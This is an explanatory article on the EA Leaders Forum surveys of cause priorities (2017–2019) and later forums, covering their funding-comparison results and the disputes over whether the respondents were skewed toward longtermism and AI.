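# The EA Leaders Forum surveys of cause priorities and the dispute over whom they represented

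## What the surveys asked and what they found

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement of people who try to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good, and then do it. Its members disagree about cause areas, the broad problems they could spend money and work on. Many support global health and poverty relief, often through charities that the evaluator GiveWell recommends. Others work to improve the lives of farmed animals, and others try to prevent catastrophes that could end or permanently damage human civilisation, chiefly from artificial intelligence (AI) and pandemics.

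Support for preventing such catastrophes often rests on longtermism, the view that most of the value of our actions lies in their effects on the long-run future. People in the movement distinguish longtermist work from near-term causes, which include global health, animal welfare and other work judged by its effects on those alive now or soon. A third category, meta work, covers building the EA community and researching which causes deserve priority. In 2019 most EA funding went to near-term causes. A rough estimate in 80,000 Hours' *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021) put total funding that year at $416 million, with 44% going to global health, 13% to farmed animals and 10% each to AI and biosecurity. Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, supplied more than half of the total.

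The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) runs conferences and an online forum, and supports local groups. It aims to grow and maintain the effective altruism movement, as West wrote in *Summary of Core Feedback Collected by CEA in Spring/Summer 2019*. 80,000 Hours is a career-advice organisation in the same movement.

Since 2016 CEA had also hosted the Leaders Forum, an invitation-only meeting of executives, researchers and other experienced staff from EA organisations, along with a few large donors and advisers. CEA invited about 100 people to the first forum, which had no particular theme, and 62 came. From 2017 CEA invited fewer people and focused the event on the movement's strategy, its health as a community and the risks it faced. *EA Leaders Forum* (Gertler 2019) described the event's purpose as discussing the movement's goals, health and trajectory. CEA later renamed the event.

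### Who ran the surveys

80,000 Hours ran and published both the 2017 and the 2018 surveys. It collected most of the answers at the forums in Oakland, in August 2017 and June 2018, and emailed the questions to others to fill gaps. People often misattribute the 2018 survey to CEA, probably because most respondents filled it in at CEA's event. CEA and 80,000 Hours compiled the questions for the 2019 survey together, and Gertler published the results for CEA that November.

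80,000 Hours drew on the answers for its career recommendations. Its *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017) also advised donors who broadly accepted the EA outlook to adjust their view of causes "quite a bit" in light of what the leaders thought. So it mattered whose views these were and what exactly the respondents had answered.

### 2017 and 2018: comparing four funds

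The first two surveys were mainly about which skills organisations lacked and how much in donations they would give up to keep a good hire. They covered cause priorities through a question about EA Funds, four pools of donated money, one each for global health and development, animal welfare, work on the long-term future and building the EA community.

In 2018 80,000 Hours asked respondents to imagine a donation of $1,000 to the EA Community Fund. They then had to name the donation to each of the other three funds that would do the same amount of good. A small figure means that the respondent thinks highly of a fund, since less money does the same work. 80,000 Hours turned the answers into scores on which the Community Fund always has 100, which amounts to this:

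score = 100 × $1,000 ÷ (the donation named as equally valuable)

Someone who thought it would take $20,000 in the Global Development Fund to match $1,000 in the Community Fund therefore gave the Global Development Fund a score of 5. Someone who thought $600 in the Long-Term Future Fund would be enough gave that fund a score of 167. These were the median scores for the two funds in 80,000 Hours' *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018). Of the survey's 37 participants, 27 answered this question.

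| Fund | 2017 median | 2018 10th percentile | 2018 median | 2018 90th percentile | Votes for best fund, 2017 | Votes for best fund, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EA Community | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 6.75 | 7 |
| Long-Term Future | 100 | 16 | 167 | 283 | 11.75 | 18 |
| Animal Welfare | 10 | 3 | 10 | 107 | 1.75 | 2 |
| Global Development | 5 | 1 | 5 | 63 | 2.75 | 1 |

Each fund's votes are the number of respondents who rated it the most cost-effective of the four. Ties were split between funds, which is why there are fractions. The 2018 votes add up to 28, although 80,000 Hours reported 27 respondents. The Long-Term Future Fund received about half of the votes in 2017 and nearly two-thirds in 2018.

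The 2017 survey had 38 participants, and its results were close to those of 2018. The median respondent in 2017 rated the Community and Long-Term Future funds equally, at ten times the value of the Animal Welfare Fund and twenty times that of the Global Development Fund. In 2018, the median ratings of the two near-term funds, Animal Welfare and Global Development, were unchanged, but the Long-Term Future Fund was rated above the Community Fund.

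Individual answers varied widely around the medians. In 2018, the Animal Welfare Fund scored 107 at the 90th percentile, slightly better than the Community Fund, while the Long-Term Future Fund scored only 16 at the 10th percentile. In 2017, the 10th and 90th percentiles of relative cost-effectiveness differed by a factor of 3,000. Some of this variation may have been noise. 80,000 Hours suspected that many people had answered hard questions quickly, and reported that many had inverted their answer to one of the trickier ones, writing 1/x instead of x.

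The scores reflect how respondents valued an extra donation to a particular fund, which is narrower than how they valued a cause. In 2017 Nick Beckstead managed both the Community Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund, and he had less other money for those areas than the managers of the other two funds had for theirs. Respondents could have valued an extra $1,000 for his funds highly for that reason alone, or because they trusted his judgement. 80,000 Hours raised these points itself. In 2018 it asked respondents whether their answers were also a good guide to the value of people going to work in the four areas, and three-quarters gave a 3 or 4 on a scale from 0 to 4. This is some evidence that they were considering more than the funds' managers.

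### Where AI came in

The fund question did not mention AI. A long-term future fund can support several kinds of work besides AI, and respondents who rated the fund highly may have been thinking of pandemics or political institutions. When 80,000 Hours invited suggestions for other funds in 2018, the replies included reducing the risk of great-power war, improving politics and speeding up scientific breakthroughs. The scores are good evidence that respondents favoured longtermist work, but much weaker evidence of how much they favoured AI within it.

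AI did appear by name in the questions about skills. Respondents in 2018 could pick up to six kinds of talent that EA as a whole would need more of over the next five years. Nineteen picked technical expertise in machine learning and AI, which put it third, behind government and policy experts (23) and operations staff (21). Only 11 said their own organisation needed it. The figures in 2017 were slightly lower, at 14 and 9.

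In 2018, 80,000 Hours added a question about how much Open Philanthropy should be willing to pay to add someone to the community who could get one of five jobs, three of them in AI. The 18 people who answered gave median values of $2.5 million for a technical AI safety researcher, the same for someone in a senior AI-related security post in the US government, and $1.43 million for an AI strategy researcher. The median values for a specialist in catastrophic biological risks and a China specialist were about $1 million each.

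These sums don't show whether leaders preferred AI to global health, because 80,000 Hours chose the five jobs from its own list of priority careers, and none was in global health or animal welfare. It also warned that the figures were hard to interpret because they depended on what each respondent thought Open Philanthropy would otherwise do with the money.

### 2019: dividing up the whole

The 2019 survey went to 56 people around the start of July, and 33 replied. This time it asked directly roughly what percentage of the community's resources should go to each of a list of cause areas over the next five years. "Resources" meant some fraction of Open Philanthropy's funding, possible gifts from other large donors, and the skills and influence of the thousand or so most engaged people.

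Gertler sorted the areas into three groups and added up the average answers:

| Group | Areas included | Average share |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term | AI (shorter timelines), AI (longer timelines), biosecurity, broad longtermist work, other extinction risks | 54.3% |
| Near-term | Global health, farm animal welfare, wild animal welfare | 23.5% |
| Meta | Building the EA community, research on cause priorities | 20.3% |

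The remaining 2% or so went to areas that respondents added themselves.

"Timelines" are guesses about how soon very advanced AI will arrive, and the questionnaire had a separate row for AI work that matters most if it arrives early. Readers who discussed the breakdown by cause cited 18% for that row and about 30% for AI altogether, which leaves about 12% for AI work that assumes longer timelines. They also cited 9% for biosecurity and 3.5% for wild animal welfare. The 18% is consistent with Gertler's remark that no single option averaged as much as 20%. AI did not look dominant when its two rows were read separately, but together they made it the largest cause by a wide margin, and larger than the three near-term causes combined.

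At the 2020 Coordination Forum, a similar event with a narrower focus and more staff from longtermist organisations, respondents gave AI 28% of an ideal portfolio and global poverty 9%. 80,000 Hours called these results very similar to those of 2019 and compared them with its own guess that the movement was then giving 13% of its money and labour to AI and 30% to global poverty. By that guess, respondents wanted AI's share to roughly double and global poverty's to fall by more than two thirds.

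Almost every respondent in 2019 gave something to all three groups rather than everything to the long-term future, and some were uneasy about AI in particular. When asked what mistakes the community might be making, one named overfunding AI or focusing too closely on it, and another feared that it would bet too much on AI and get nothing for it. Gertler put little weight on the averages. He thought most people had probably answered quickly and that the numbers depended on who had been invited and who had replied. He saw them mainly as a check on extreme claims, such as the idea that leaders cared only about longtermism.

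CEA advised against comparing the 2018 and 2019 results because the categories differed too much for a comparison to be productive. The questions also differed, since the 2018 question was about the next $1,000 and the 2019 question was about the whole budget. A person could consistently think that an extra donation does twenty times as much good in the Community Fund as in the Global Development Fund and still give global health a tenth of the total, perhaps because the best opportunities in any one area run out, or because a movement with several causes is healthier than a movement with one. The near-term share of 23.5% in 2019 is therefore not evidence that leaders came to favor near-term causes more after 2018.

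### The contrast with the wider community

These results became contentious because 80,000 Hours itself compared them, in both 2017 and 2018, with the EA Survey, a recurring questionnaire open to anyone who identifies with effective altruism, however loosely. In the 2017 EA Survey, 41% of 1,450 respondents named poverty reduction as their top priority. Among the leaders surveyed that year, the Global Development Fund received 2.75 of 23 votes, or 12%.

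The gap does not come from the way the EA Survey divided up the causes, at least in 2017. In the figures behind *EA Survey 2017 Series Cause Area Preferences* (2017), 601 people put global poverty first, more than the 237 for AI and the 150 for other work on the far future combined. Two years later the categories mattered more. Global poverty was still the most popular single cause in Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2019*, but when respondents had to choose among a few broad areas, the long-term future came first with 41%.

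The two sets of surveys also measure slightly different things. Naming a top cause differs from rating funds or dividing a budget, as Benjamin Todd acknowledged in *New data suggests the 'leaders'' priorities represent the core of the community* (2020). But wording alone is unlikely to explain a gap as wide as the one in 2017, which 80,000 Hours took to suggest a significant difference of opinion. It offered three possible explanations. The leaders might have met good arguments for longtermism that the wider membership had not. They might have come to believe in it for bad reasons, such as intellectual fashion or a taste for counterintuitive conclusions. Or the forum's organisers might have invited too many longtermists.

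## Whether the sample was skewed, and whether that changed the result

The suspicion that the surveys had reached too many longtermists has existed since the surveys began. When 80,000 Hours announced the 2017 results on the EA Forum, the movement's online discussion site, Jacy Reese replied with a count of who had answered. Reese had taken the survey and worked at the Sentience Institute, a research group whose work falls between animal welfare and the long-term future.

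He sorted the respondents by employer and got 14 in meta work, 12.5 in work on the far future, 3 in global poverty and 1.5 in animal welfare. The halves come from splitting his own institute between two causes. He guessed that the five unaffiliated respondents divided in much the same way. He thought that meta and far-future work were bound to come out on top with a sample like that, and that 80,000 Hours should not have presented the answers about causes as the views of EA leaders in general.

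Reese traced the imbalance to the way 80,000 Hours had chosen organisations, which seemed to favour those founded after EA had taken shape as a movement. Such a rule favours research on the far future, which is a newer field than poverty relief. He listed poverty and animal charities that seemed to him as much a part of EA as some of the research institutes in the sample, including the Against Malaria Foundation and the Good Food Institute, which promotes alternatives to meat. He also noted that the rule happened to favour the causes 80,000 Hours itself considers most important.

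Robert Wiblin, then research director at 80,000 Hours, had picked the sample. He had looked for organisations with full-time staff that were a founding part of the EA movement, had been founded by people who strongly identified with it, or were now mostly led by such people. He thought the Against Malaria Foundation met none of these criteria, though he was happy to be corrected. He added that the article named the participating organisations near the top, so readers could see whose views they were getting. Reese thought most people would not read the whole article and work out the caveats for themselves, so the authors needed to state them up front.

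Wiblin's rule is a sensible way to find organisations that belong to the movement, but the sample did not follow it strictly. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had a respondent in both 2017 and 2018, though it is hard to see how it met any of the three conditions. 80,000 Hours explained in 2018 that it had also included some community leaders who worked elsewhere. The same exception could have covered committed effective altruists at poverty charities, but the main 2018 sample included nobody from any charity recommended by GiveWell or by Animal Charity Evaluators, its counterpart for animal welfare.

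Reese's count may have understated the problem. Two of the three poverty respondents were GiveWell staff, who gave Wiblin one vote for the best fund but no numerical ratings, because they did not have a clear enough view. So at most one person from a poverty organisation can have influenced the 2017 medians. Wiblin also said that specialists in a single cause were more inclined to skip the question. However, he gave extra weight to researchers whose job was to compare causes, and their answers were close to those of the full sample. 80,000 Hours also found that weighting the 2017 answers by the budget of each respondent's organisation made little difference.

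Reese also raised a problem that no choice of sample would fix. If many leaders favour the far future because of a single argument, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom's calculation of how many beings could exist in it, a survey of leaders counts that argument many times. He suggested asking leaders to rate the individual arguments, or to say how much their opinions depended on those of their peers. Wiblin agreed that the movement should be wary of everyone piling on to the same causes.

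### The 2019 guest list

In the post publishing the 2019 results, Gertler warned that they did not represent everyone in EA, or even every leader of an EA organisation. One commenter thought this made the respondents sound like a more or less random selection of leaders. To the commenter, the listed organisations looked mostly longtermist, and about half of the respondents seemed to be based in London, with another 30% in the San Francisco Bay Area. The commenter also thought seven organisations were missing: GiveWell, Charity Entrepreneurship, Vegan Outreach, Rethink Priorities, One for the World, Founders Pledge and LEAN, a network for local groups.

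Gertler named the employers of 27 of the 33 respondents, and the list supports the complaint. Six respondents worked at Open Philanthropy and four at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre concerned with the long-term future. Animal Charity Evaluators and the Good Food Institute had one each, and no organisation devoted to global health appeared. The commenter argued that a wish to spend 30% of the movement's resources on AI means something very different if the survey left out the people who favour other causes.

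Gertler replied that CEA had invited people from three of the seven organisations, but that they had either stayed away or not filled in the survey. He thought the list would have looked more diverse if everyone had answered. The other four organisations had nobody on the invitation list. A commenter from Rethink Charity, the parent organisation of Rethink Priorities and LEAN, said that those two were among the four and that CEA had invited them in earlier years. LessWrong, a discussion site whose users have long worried about AI, also lost its place on the shorter list, so the cuts did not affect only people focused on near-term causes.

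CEA said it aimed to gather people who shape the movement's overall direction, whatever cause they work on. Gertler gave the Against Malaria Foundation as an example of an organisation this left out. He knew of nobody at the foundation with both a strong interest in the movement as a whole and experience of building it, and he doubted that its chief executive would get much out of most sessions. The commenter accepted the aim but pointed out that deciding who shapes a movement is far more subjective than listing organisations, and depends much more on whom the organisers know.

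Max Dalton, CEA's interim director during the forum and by then its executive director, largely agreed. He said that Amy Labenz, who ran the event, drew up a longlist with suggestions from outside advisers. She, Dalton and their colleague Julia Wise then voted yes, no or maybe on each name, and Labenz made the final decision. Dalton expected that their networks and their assumptions about people and organisations had biased the selection somewhat. He suggested thinking of the attendees as "some people who CEA staff think it would be useful to get together".

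Dalton therefore thought calling the event the Leaders Forum was probably a mistake, although some colleagues worried that a new name would cause confusion. He also faulted the framing of the post, which other people at CEA had read before it went out. Despite the post's disclaimers, its title suggested that these were the leaders' priorities and that readers should probably move towards them. Dalton thought readers should move less than the title suggested. He made these substantial concessions alongside a broader one about how CEA had promoted longtermism.

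CEA conceded less on secrecy. Another commenter asked whether it had invited representatives of nine named organisations, and if not, why not. Gertler had meant to answer yes or no for each, but declined because one of the organisations asked him not to, and answering for the other eight would have identified it. He explained that some groups did nearly all their work outside EA and might not want a public link to a movement with a mixed reputation.

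The questioner doubted that this was the real reason, since nearly all of the nine worked within EA and few outsiders read the EA Forum. CEA could hold a secret meeting or a public one, the questioner argued, but this one had "some trappings of transparency" while much of the substance was withheld. Gertler insisted that the reason was genuine. He added that CEA also feared people would read too much into a fairly ad hoc list, and said that the event had skewed longtermist. An employee of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group that had sent people to the Leaders Forum, defended CEA, arguing that an all-or-nothing rule would only lead CEA to publish less.

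Because of the refusal, outsiders could not separate bias in whom CEA invited from bias in who replied. They could still estimate how much the missing replies might have changed the result. If the 23 of the 56 recipients who did not answer would have given 60% of resources to near-term causes and 25% to long-term ones, roughly the reverse of what the respondents chose, the averages for all 56 would have been about 42% for long-term work and 38% for near-term work. Missing replies are therefore unlikely to explain why long-term work came first, although they could explain much of the size of its lead. No similar estimate is possible for the people CEA never invited.

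### 80,000 Hours' own checks

The evidence is better for the 2018 survey, because 80,000 Hours tested its own sample. It first sorted respondents by the field they worked in. Ten worked on the long-term future, eight on meta research, seven on movement building, four on animal welfare, two on poverty and five on something else. It conceded that the sample was imbalanced but offered an innocent explanation, which was that people tend to work on whatever they think matters most. If the leaders all came to believe in a new cause, many would be working on it within a few years.

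That is a fair point, so a lopsided sample does not by itself prove that anyone chose it unfairly. The simplest version of the charge, that longtermist staff just voted for their own field, is wrong. The sample included only ten such staff, so at least eight of the Long-Term Future Fund's 18 votes came from people who worked on something else. Some of those people may have worked at meta organisations sympathetic to longtermism.

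80,000 Hours next gave each organisation one vote, split among its respondents, to check that larger organisations had not decided the outcome. Its conclusions did not change substantially. But equal votes only correct the balance among organisations already in the sample. Of the 20 that 80,000 Hours named, only GiveWell and Charity Science: Health worked mainly on global poverty, so the change could add little weight to that cause.

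In the most informative check, 80,000 Hours approached 20 people outside the sample. They worked at GiveWell, or at charities that GiveWell or Animal Charity Evaluators had recommended at some point, and had thought of themselves primarily as effective altruists before taking the job. 80,000 Hours reasoned that if they preferred their own causes, the survey's results depended on debatable choices about whom to include, but if they rated long-term work as highly as their own, that would point to general agreement among the movement's staff.

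Thirteen people replied, but two said they knew too little about long-term work to rate it. That left six people in animal welfare and five in global poverty who compared all four funds. 80,000 Hours added these 11 responses to the original 27. The scores below use the same scale as before.

| Fund | Median, leaders | Median, poverty and animal staff | Median, combined | Best-fund votes, leaders | Best-fund votes, poverty and animal staff | Best-fund votes, combined |
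|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EA Community | 100 | 100 | 100 | 22% | 26% | 23% |
| Long-Term Future | 167 | 100 | 100 | 67% | 21% | 54% |
| Animal Welfare | 10 | 133 | 23 | 4% | 35% | 13% |
| Global Development | 5 | 33 | 10 | 7% | 18% | 11% |

80,000 Hours gives the combined sample as 39 people, although 27 and 11 add up to 38. The leaders' percentages for the two near-term funds are also swapped relative to its vote counts. Neither discrepancy affects what follows.

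Among the leaders alone, the Long-Term Future Fund's median was about 17 times that of the Animal Welfare Fund (167 to 10). With the extra staff, it was about four times as high (100 to 23). Its advantage over the Global Development Fund fell from about 33 times to 10 times. The Long-Term Future Fund still beat both near-term funds, but it now only tied with the Community Fund. Adding eleven people cut the gap with animal welfare by three-quarters, so the critics were right that the size of the leaders' preference depended heavily on who was included.

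The order of the funds depended much less on who was in the sample. If poverty and animal staff had made up half of the sample and had voted as these 11 did, the Long-Term Future Fund would still have come first with 44% of the votes, against 24% for the Community Fund and about 20% for the Animal Welfare Fund. Such staff would have had to make up about four-fifths of the sample for the Animal Welfare Fund to overtake it. The Global Development Fund would not have overtaken it whatever their share, because even these staff gave Global Development slightly fewer votes than the Long-Term Future Fund.

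One reason is that people in near-term causes do not vote as a bloc. The animal welfare staff gave the Global Development Fund none of their best-fund votes and 83% of their worst-fund votes, so adding them to the sample helped animal welfare but not global poverty. The five poverty staff were divided. They gave 40% of their best-fund votes to the Global Development Fund and 30% each to the Community and Long-Term Future funds, but they also gave the Long-Term Future Fund half of their worst-fund votes.

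These percentages are imprecise because so few people answered. Of the 11 people's votes for the best fund, 47% went to the Community and Long-Term Future funds. Even if 80,000 Hours had chosen these people at random from everyone in such jobs, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about a fifth to three-quarters. Among the poverty staff, one person changing their answer would move a result by 20 percentage points. 80,000 Hours also approached only people who already identified with EA, so their answers can't be used to infer what most staff at these charities think.

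Even this small sample refutes the idea that only people working on longtermism or on building the movement rated the long-term future highly. 80,000 Hours also noted that several people in poverty and animal work rated other funds at least as highly as their own, while nobody in the original sample who worked on movement building or the long-term future rated direct work on poverty or animals as equally cost-effective. It took all this as "some evidence" that its finding was robust. That seems right about which causes the leaders preferred, but too generous about how strongly they preferred them.

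### The same problem in later surveys

Neither CEA nor 80,000 Hours published a similar check for 2019. In 2024, Rethink Priorities worked with them to survey people at the Meta Coordination Forum, a later gathering of the same kind, and received 25 responses. It also sent a shorter version to other organisations associated with EA, but only seven people replied, so its report focused on the forum and gave no separate results on causes for the outside group.

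The forum's attendees divided resources more evenly than the 2019 respondents had. On average they wanted 45% to go to longtermist causes and 46% to near-term ones, with the near-term share split about equally between humans and animals. AI's share, 27%, was about the same as in 2019. In figures Rethink Priorities adjusted for comparison, global health rose from 10.9% to 16.2% over the same period, and farm animal welfare rose from 9.5% to 15.2%.

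The guest list had changed by 2024, so the apparent swing back towards near-term causes may not reflect a change of heart among the movement's leaders. CEA had chosen that year's attendees with a particular focus on EA's branding and on funding decisions. Rethink Priorities gave a similar warning about a sharp fall since 2023 in agreement that the movement should promote AI safety more than other EA ideas. Anyone who distrusts the 2019 figures because of how CEA chose its guests has the same reason to distrust the apparent swing. Participants also had only 30 minutes for the survey, and some said afterwards that they had felt rushed.

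A February 2026 survey of AI safety leaders drew the objection about framing again. It surveyed people due to attend the Summit on Existential Security, a CEA event for people working on threats to humanity's survival, and 59 respondents agreed to have their answers published. Their median estimate of the chance that humanity would go extinct or permanently lose power before 2100 was 25%. When asked where the field should direct more resources, 43 of the 59 chose the danger that people would use AI to take over, for example by setting up a permanent authoritarian state.

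One critic called the process an echo chamber. The organisers had invited people partly because they shared a set of ideas, and had given them memos by prominent members of the group, several of which stressed this danger. They had then polled the guests and presented the results as the view of leaders and key thinkers in AI safety. The critic guessed that the group accounted for about 30% of thinking in the field. In reply, an organiser accepted that the guest list was selective but thought the memos had mattered less, because attendees' votes had soon determined which memos were most prominent and many people had probably answered the survey before reading any.

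The risk estimates have a further problem that even a fair invitation list would not fix. Another commenter pointed out that people who think highly advanced AI is far away, or not very dangerous, seldom make a career of AI safety. The survey's write-up also acknowledged this.

Another critic cared less about the average guest than about the few people who lead each school of thought, since an event of this size also includes many people who aren't leaders. By this standard, a good guest list would include the sharpest critics of the consensus from each school. The critic named five schools that the event might have neglected, including academic machine-learning researchers and campaigners for a pause in AI development. One attendee estimated that about two and a half of the five were decently represented.

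## Whether CEA pushed AI from the top down

By the time Gertler published the 2019 results, people in the movement had been complaining for more than a year that CEA passed off its own views about causes as those of effective altruism as a whole. This probably helps explain why critics quickly suspected the guest list.

Joey Savoie, a co-founder of Charity Entrepreneurship, which helps people start new charities, set out the complaint in August 2018. He argued that anything meant as a public face of EA should reflect the views of a suitably broad range of effective altruists. Someone who concluded, on EA grounds, that Fair Trade was the best cause might be right, but would still mislead newcomers by telling them that EA was all about Fair Trade. Savoie's objection therefore did not depend on AI being a poor choice of cause.

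His best-known example was the second edition of the *Effective Altruism Handbook*, a collection of introductory essays that CEA had published earlier that year. One reader had counted the pages and found that AI took up 45.7% of the sections on causes. The reader added that reasons someone might not choose animals or global poverty took up more than half of the articles on those causes. Savoie thought people would have reacted less strongly if the Handbook had not seemed part of a trend.

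He also disliked the claim that EA was no longer short of money, which he thought was true of work on the far future but not of the whole movement. He had heard from several people that CEA kept tight control of local groups and steered them towards AI and the far future, though he admitted this was hard to quantify. But he praised the EA Forum, which CEA ran, for its surprising diversity.

### Two counts of the same conference

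Savoie's other main piece of evidence was EA Global, CEA's series of large conferences. He counted 11.5 hours of talks in 2018 on existential risk (threats that could end humanity or permanently ruin its future), 4.5 on animal welfare and 3 on global poverty. Amy Labenz, who chose the conference's content, replied with a much more even breakdown, in which 25% of the talks were about AI and other catastrophic risks, 21% about animals and 14% about global health.

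Much of the gap arises because Savoie and Labenz divided by different totals. Savoie left out talks on meta subjects, such as career advice, although he thought many of them were really about existential risk. Labenz included them, along with separate categories for policy and "other". The last column below removes those categories from her figures.

| Subject | Savoie, hours | Savoie, share of hours | Labenz, share of all talks | Labenz, share of talks on these three causes |
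|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk | 11.5 | 61% | 25% | 42% |
| Animal welfare | 4.5 | 24% | 21% | 35% |
| Global health and poverty | 3 | 16% | 14% | 23% |
| Meta, policy and other | not counted | – | 39% | – |

That closes nearly half the gap between 25% and 61%. The rest must come from how Labenz and Savoie sorted individual talks, or from Savoie's use of hours, which gives long sessions more weight. Even if Labenz had put every talk on policy and "other" subjects under existential risk, its share would have been 57%, a little below Savoie's figure.

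Both counts are correct, and both put global health last of the three causes, which was the point that mattered most to Savoie. At the time, global health was the most popular cause in the EA Survey. Labenz said she did consider the balance of causes when choosing speakers and had improved it since 2015 and 2016. She agreed with a critic that CEA's choice of animal welfare speakers in those years "left a lot to be desired". By 2018 she was consulting about 25 outside advisers, but when people asked for their names, she said she would need to check with the advisers first.

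### How a survey could carry influence

A survey of leaders can influence which causes people work on, even though it looks more neutral than a handbook because it only reports opinions. 80,000 Hours also used its surveys to advise donors and people choosing careers. If readers follow such advice, more of them work on the causes that leaders favour, and some later become leaders and are surveyed themselves.

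According to rules that a critic quoted in 2022, CEA judged its grants to local groups after a year, mainly by how many of a group's members had reached the interview stage for internships or graduate programmes in priority areas. CEA based its list of qualifying roles on 80,000 Hours' list of priority careers, most of which were longtermist. An organiser who wanted the grant renewed therefore had a reason to steer members towards those careers. This is stronger evidence for Savoie's complaint about local groups than any he offered. Dalton replied that CEA no longer used those criteria.

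Zach Robinson, who became CEA's chief executive in February 2024, described a similar loop in *CEA will continue to take a principles-first approach to EA* (2024). People could cite surveys from the Meta Coordination Forum as a reason to focus more on existential risk. CEA might then invite more people who work on it, and respondents to the next survey would favour that focus even more. Robinson offered this as a worry about deferring to experts and did not say it had happened.

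### CEA's position in 2018

Two CEA staff members, Vaughan and Hesketh-Rowe, responded to the debate that August. They wrote that the EA community should be cause-impartial but not cause-agnostic. They used "impartial" to mean starting with no favourite cause and choosing between causes by estimating how much good each would do, and "agnostic" to mean not choosing at all. They thought CEA's own work should mostly be useful whichever causes turned out to be most important.

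They separated descriptive work, which reflects what people in the movement are doing and thinking about, from prescriptive work, which is based on a view about where the movement should go. CEA's newsletter was descriptive, while helping people into jobs that CEA considered high-impact was prescriptive. They wanted the EA Forum, EA Funds and EA Global to lean towards description, because CEA provided them for everyone.

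They admitted that they did not know whom CEA should represent. If it followed everyone who identified with EA, it might have to work on problems that experts thought unimportant, but if it followed the leaders, it might neglect what most members cared about. They expected the answer to be a mixture of the two but could not say in what proportion.

One commenter liked the policy but doubted that CEA was following it. Staff at EA London, a local group, had worried that they would need to focus more on the far future to get CEA funding. CEA also wrote on its website that it put most of its credence in a worldview on which the long-term future is most of what matters, and was "more optimistic about others who roughly share this worldview". Vaughan replied that none of this counted against impartiality, since CEA had reached its views by comparing causes impartially. He said he would find it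 odd for a major EA organisation to have no view.

Vaughan's reply is consistent with his definition, but it doesn't address Savoie's complaint. An organisation can choose its favourite cause by a fair method and still mislead people if it presents the result as everyone's opinion. The commenter suggested a solution from the civil service, where an official briefing a minister might spend 85% of the paper on a neutral account of the options and the last 15% on a clearly marked recommendation. The minister can accept some bias in the recommendation as long as the rest is trustworthy.

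In the same exchange, Vaughan wrote that longtermism was emerging as an intellectual consensus in the movement. A commenter who had copy-edited the post disagreed, citing poverty's clear lead in the 2017 EA Survey. Vaughan replied that he had meant something like the "influence-weighted opinion" of effective altruists, and conceded that the influential people he knew might not be representative. Another commenter argued that CEA was so powerful that any view it promoted would eventually become the consensus, because people who disagreed would leave.

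### Dalton's admission and the survey he proposed

Dalton went much further in December 2019, writing in the discussion of that year's Leaders Forum results that CEA had a history of pushing longtermism in "somewhat underhand ways", and that people were right to be suspicious of its approach to causes. His example was the 2018 Handbook, which he had published himself. He had not consulted enough researchers who weren't longtermists, and the result probably gave AI safety too much space while appearing to represent EA.

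Dalton's admission is the critics' strongest piece of evidence, because it comes from the head of CEA and goes against the organisation's interest. But it concerns how CEA presented longtermism, and Dalton did not say that CEA had planned the surveys or the guest list as part of a campaign.

As a remedy, he wanted CEA to be more agnostic about causes, though its staff had rejected the word "agnostic" the year before. CEA would look for hard-to-game ways to decide how much to talk about each cause. For instance, it might pay an independent contractor to find and survey people who had spent more than two years comparing causes full-time.

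By 2022 Dalton had tried and failed a couple of times to commission such a survey. He still wanted one, now of anyone who had spent more than a year on the question, and offered to help find funding. Critics doubted that it would settle much. One, a committed longtermist, argued that people who spend years comparing causes are likely to think the answer is hard to find and rather esoteric. People who heard about EA in 2013 and immediately began earning money to give to the global poor would hardly appear in the sample. Similarly, the critic said, learning that philosophers of religion believe in God more often than other philosophers do shouldn't make anyone much more confident that God exists.

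The philosopher Michael Plant objected that many of the experts would hold their jobs partly because of their views. If the Future of Humanity Institute hired another hundred people, we would learn little more about expert opinion by polling them, just as we learn little more about the day's events by reading more copies of the same newspaper. Dalton accepted that any such survey would have selection biases but still preferred it to his staff's best guess. Dalton's proposal had the same weakness as the Leaders Forum surveys, since someone would have to decide who counted as an expert.

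### What CEA did afterwards

CEA repeated part of Dalton's admission in *Mistakes we've made*, a public list it last updated in January 2024. In the list, CEA admits that it presented some projects as broadly EA when they overrepresented causes it favoured. Its examples include the 2018 Handbook and the Leaders Forum, to which it says it invited a disproportionate number of longtermists. From late 2017 until early 2021, the reading list on the homepage of effectivealtruism.org, which CEA ran, covered several longtermist causes but not global poverty. An in-depth course CEA launched in 2021 also gave global health and animal welfare less attention than AI safety and biological risks.

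An anonymous critic who reviewed CEA's community-building work in 2022 thought CEA's list of its mistakes understated how many it had made and how long they had lasted. The critic had told CEA about the reading list in March 2021, but over a year later CEA still had not added it to the list of mistakes, nor had it added the in-depth course or a skewed page of resources on the same site. CEA has since added all three. The critic gave CEA credit for having fewer problems under Dalton's management, but considered its treatment of causes the most significant ongoing mistake.

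The main dispute was over the third edition of the Handbook. It drew on an eight-week introductory course, and Plant complained that three of the course's five sections on causes were longtermist. He recalled that Gertler, who adapted the course into the Handbook, had told him people outside longtermism had little or no input into it. Gertler replied that he had written to four people about the new edition, received useful comments from two, including Plant, and made many changes. He counted three near-term sections, four longtermist ones and one neutral one. The critic answered that much of the reading in the three near-term sections was about general ideas such as triage, whereas the longtermist sections argued directly for longtermist causes. Both agreed that the third edition was more balanced than the second, and the critic thought the fourth was better still.

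Dalton apologised in 2022 for his part in several of these mistakes, but he often regretted a project's name more than the project itself. CEA's first round of EA Grants, for example, gave about 16 times as much to longtermist projects as to poverty and animal welfare combined. Dalton thought it had made some good grants but should have used a name without "EA" in it. He also wanted CEA's materials to reflect the range of expert opinion, which he thought meant making them 70–80% longtermist or focused on existential risk. He later lowered this to 60% after more research and conversations. Readers objected that such an important decision had come out in a comment thread.

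CEA then published a policy, *Moderation and Content*, which says that about a third of its introductory material covers general principles. Of the material on particular causes, roughly 50% is about existential risk, 20% global development, 15% animal welfare and 15% other subjects. CEA says it gives weight to the movement's founders, highly engaged members and experts on comparing causes, and "not too much weight" to the full EA Survey sample. Its rough research suggested that each of the three favoured groups would give more than half of EA's future resources to existential risk. CEA also allows more space for causes that are harder to explain, such as AI, and then moves the balance back a little so that readers don't feel they are supposed to reach one conclusion.

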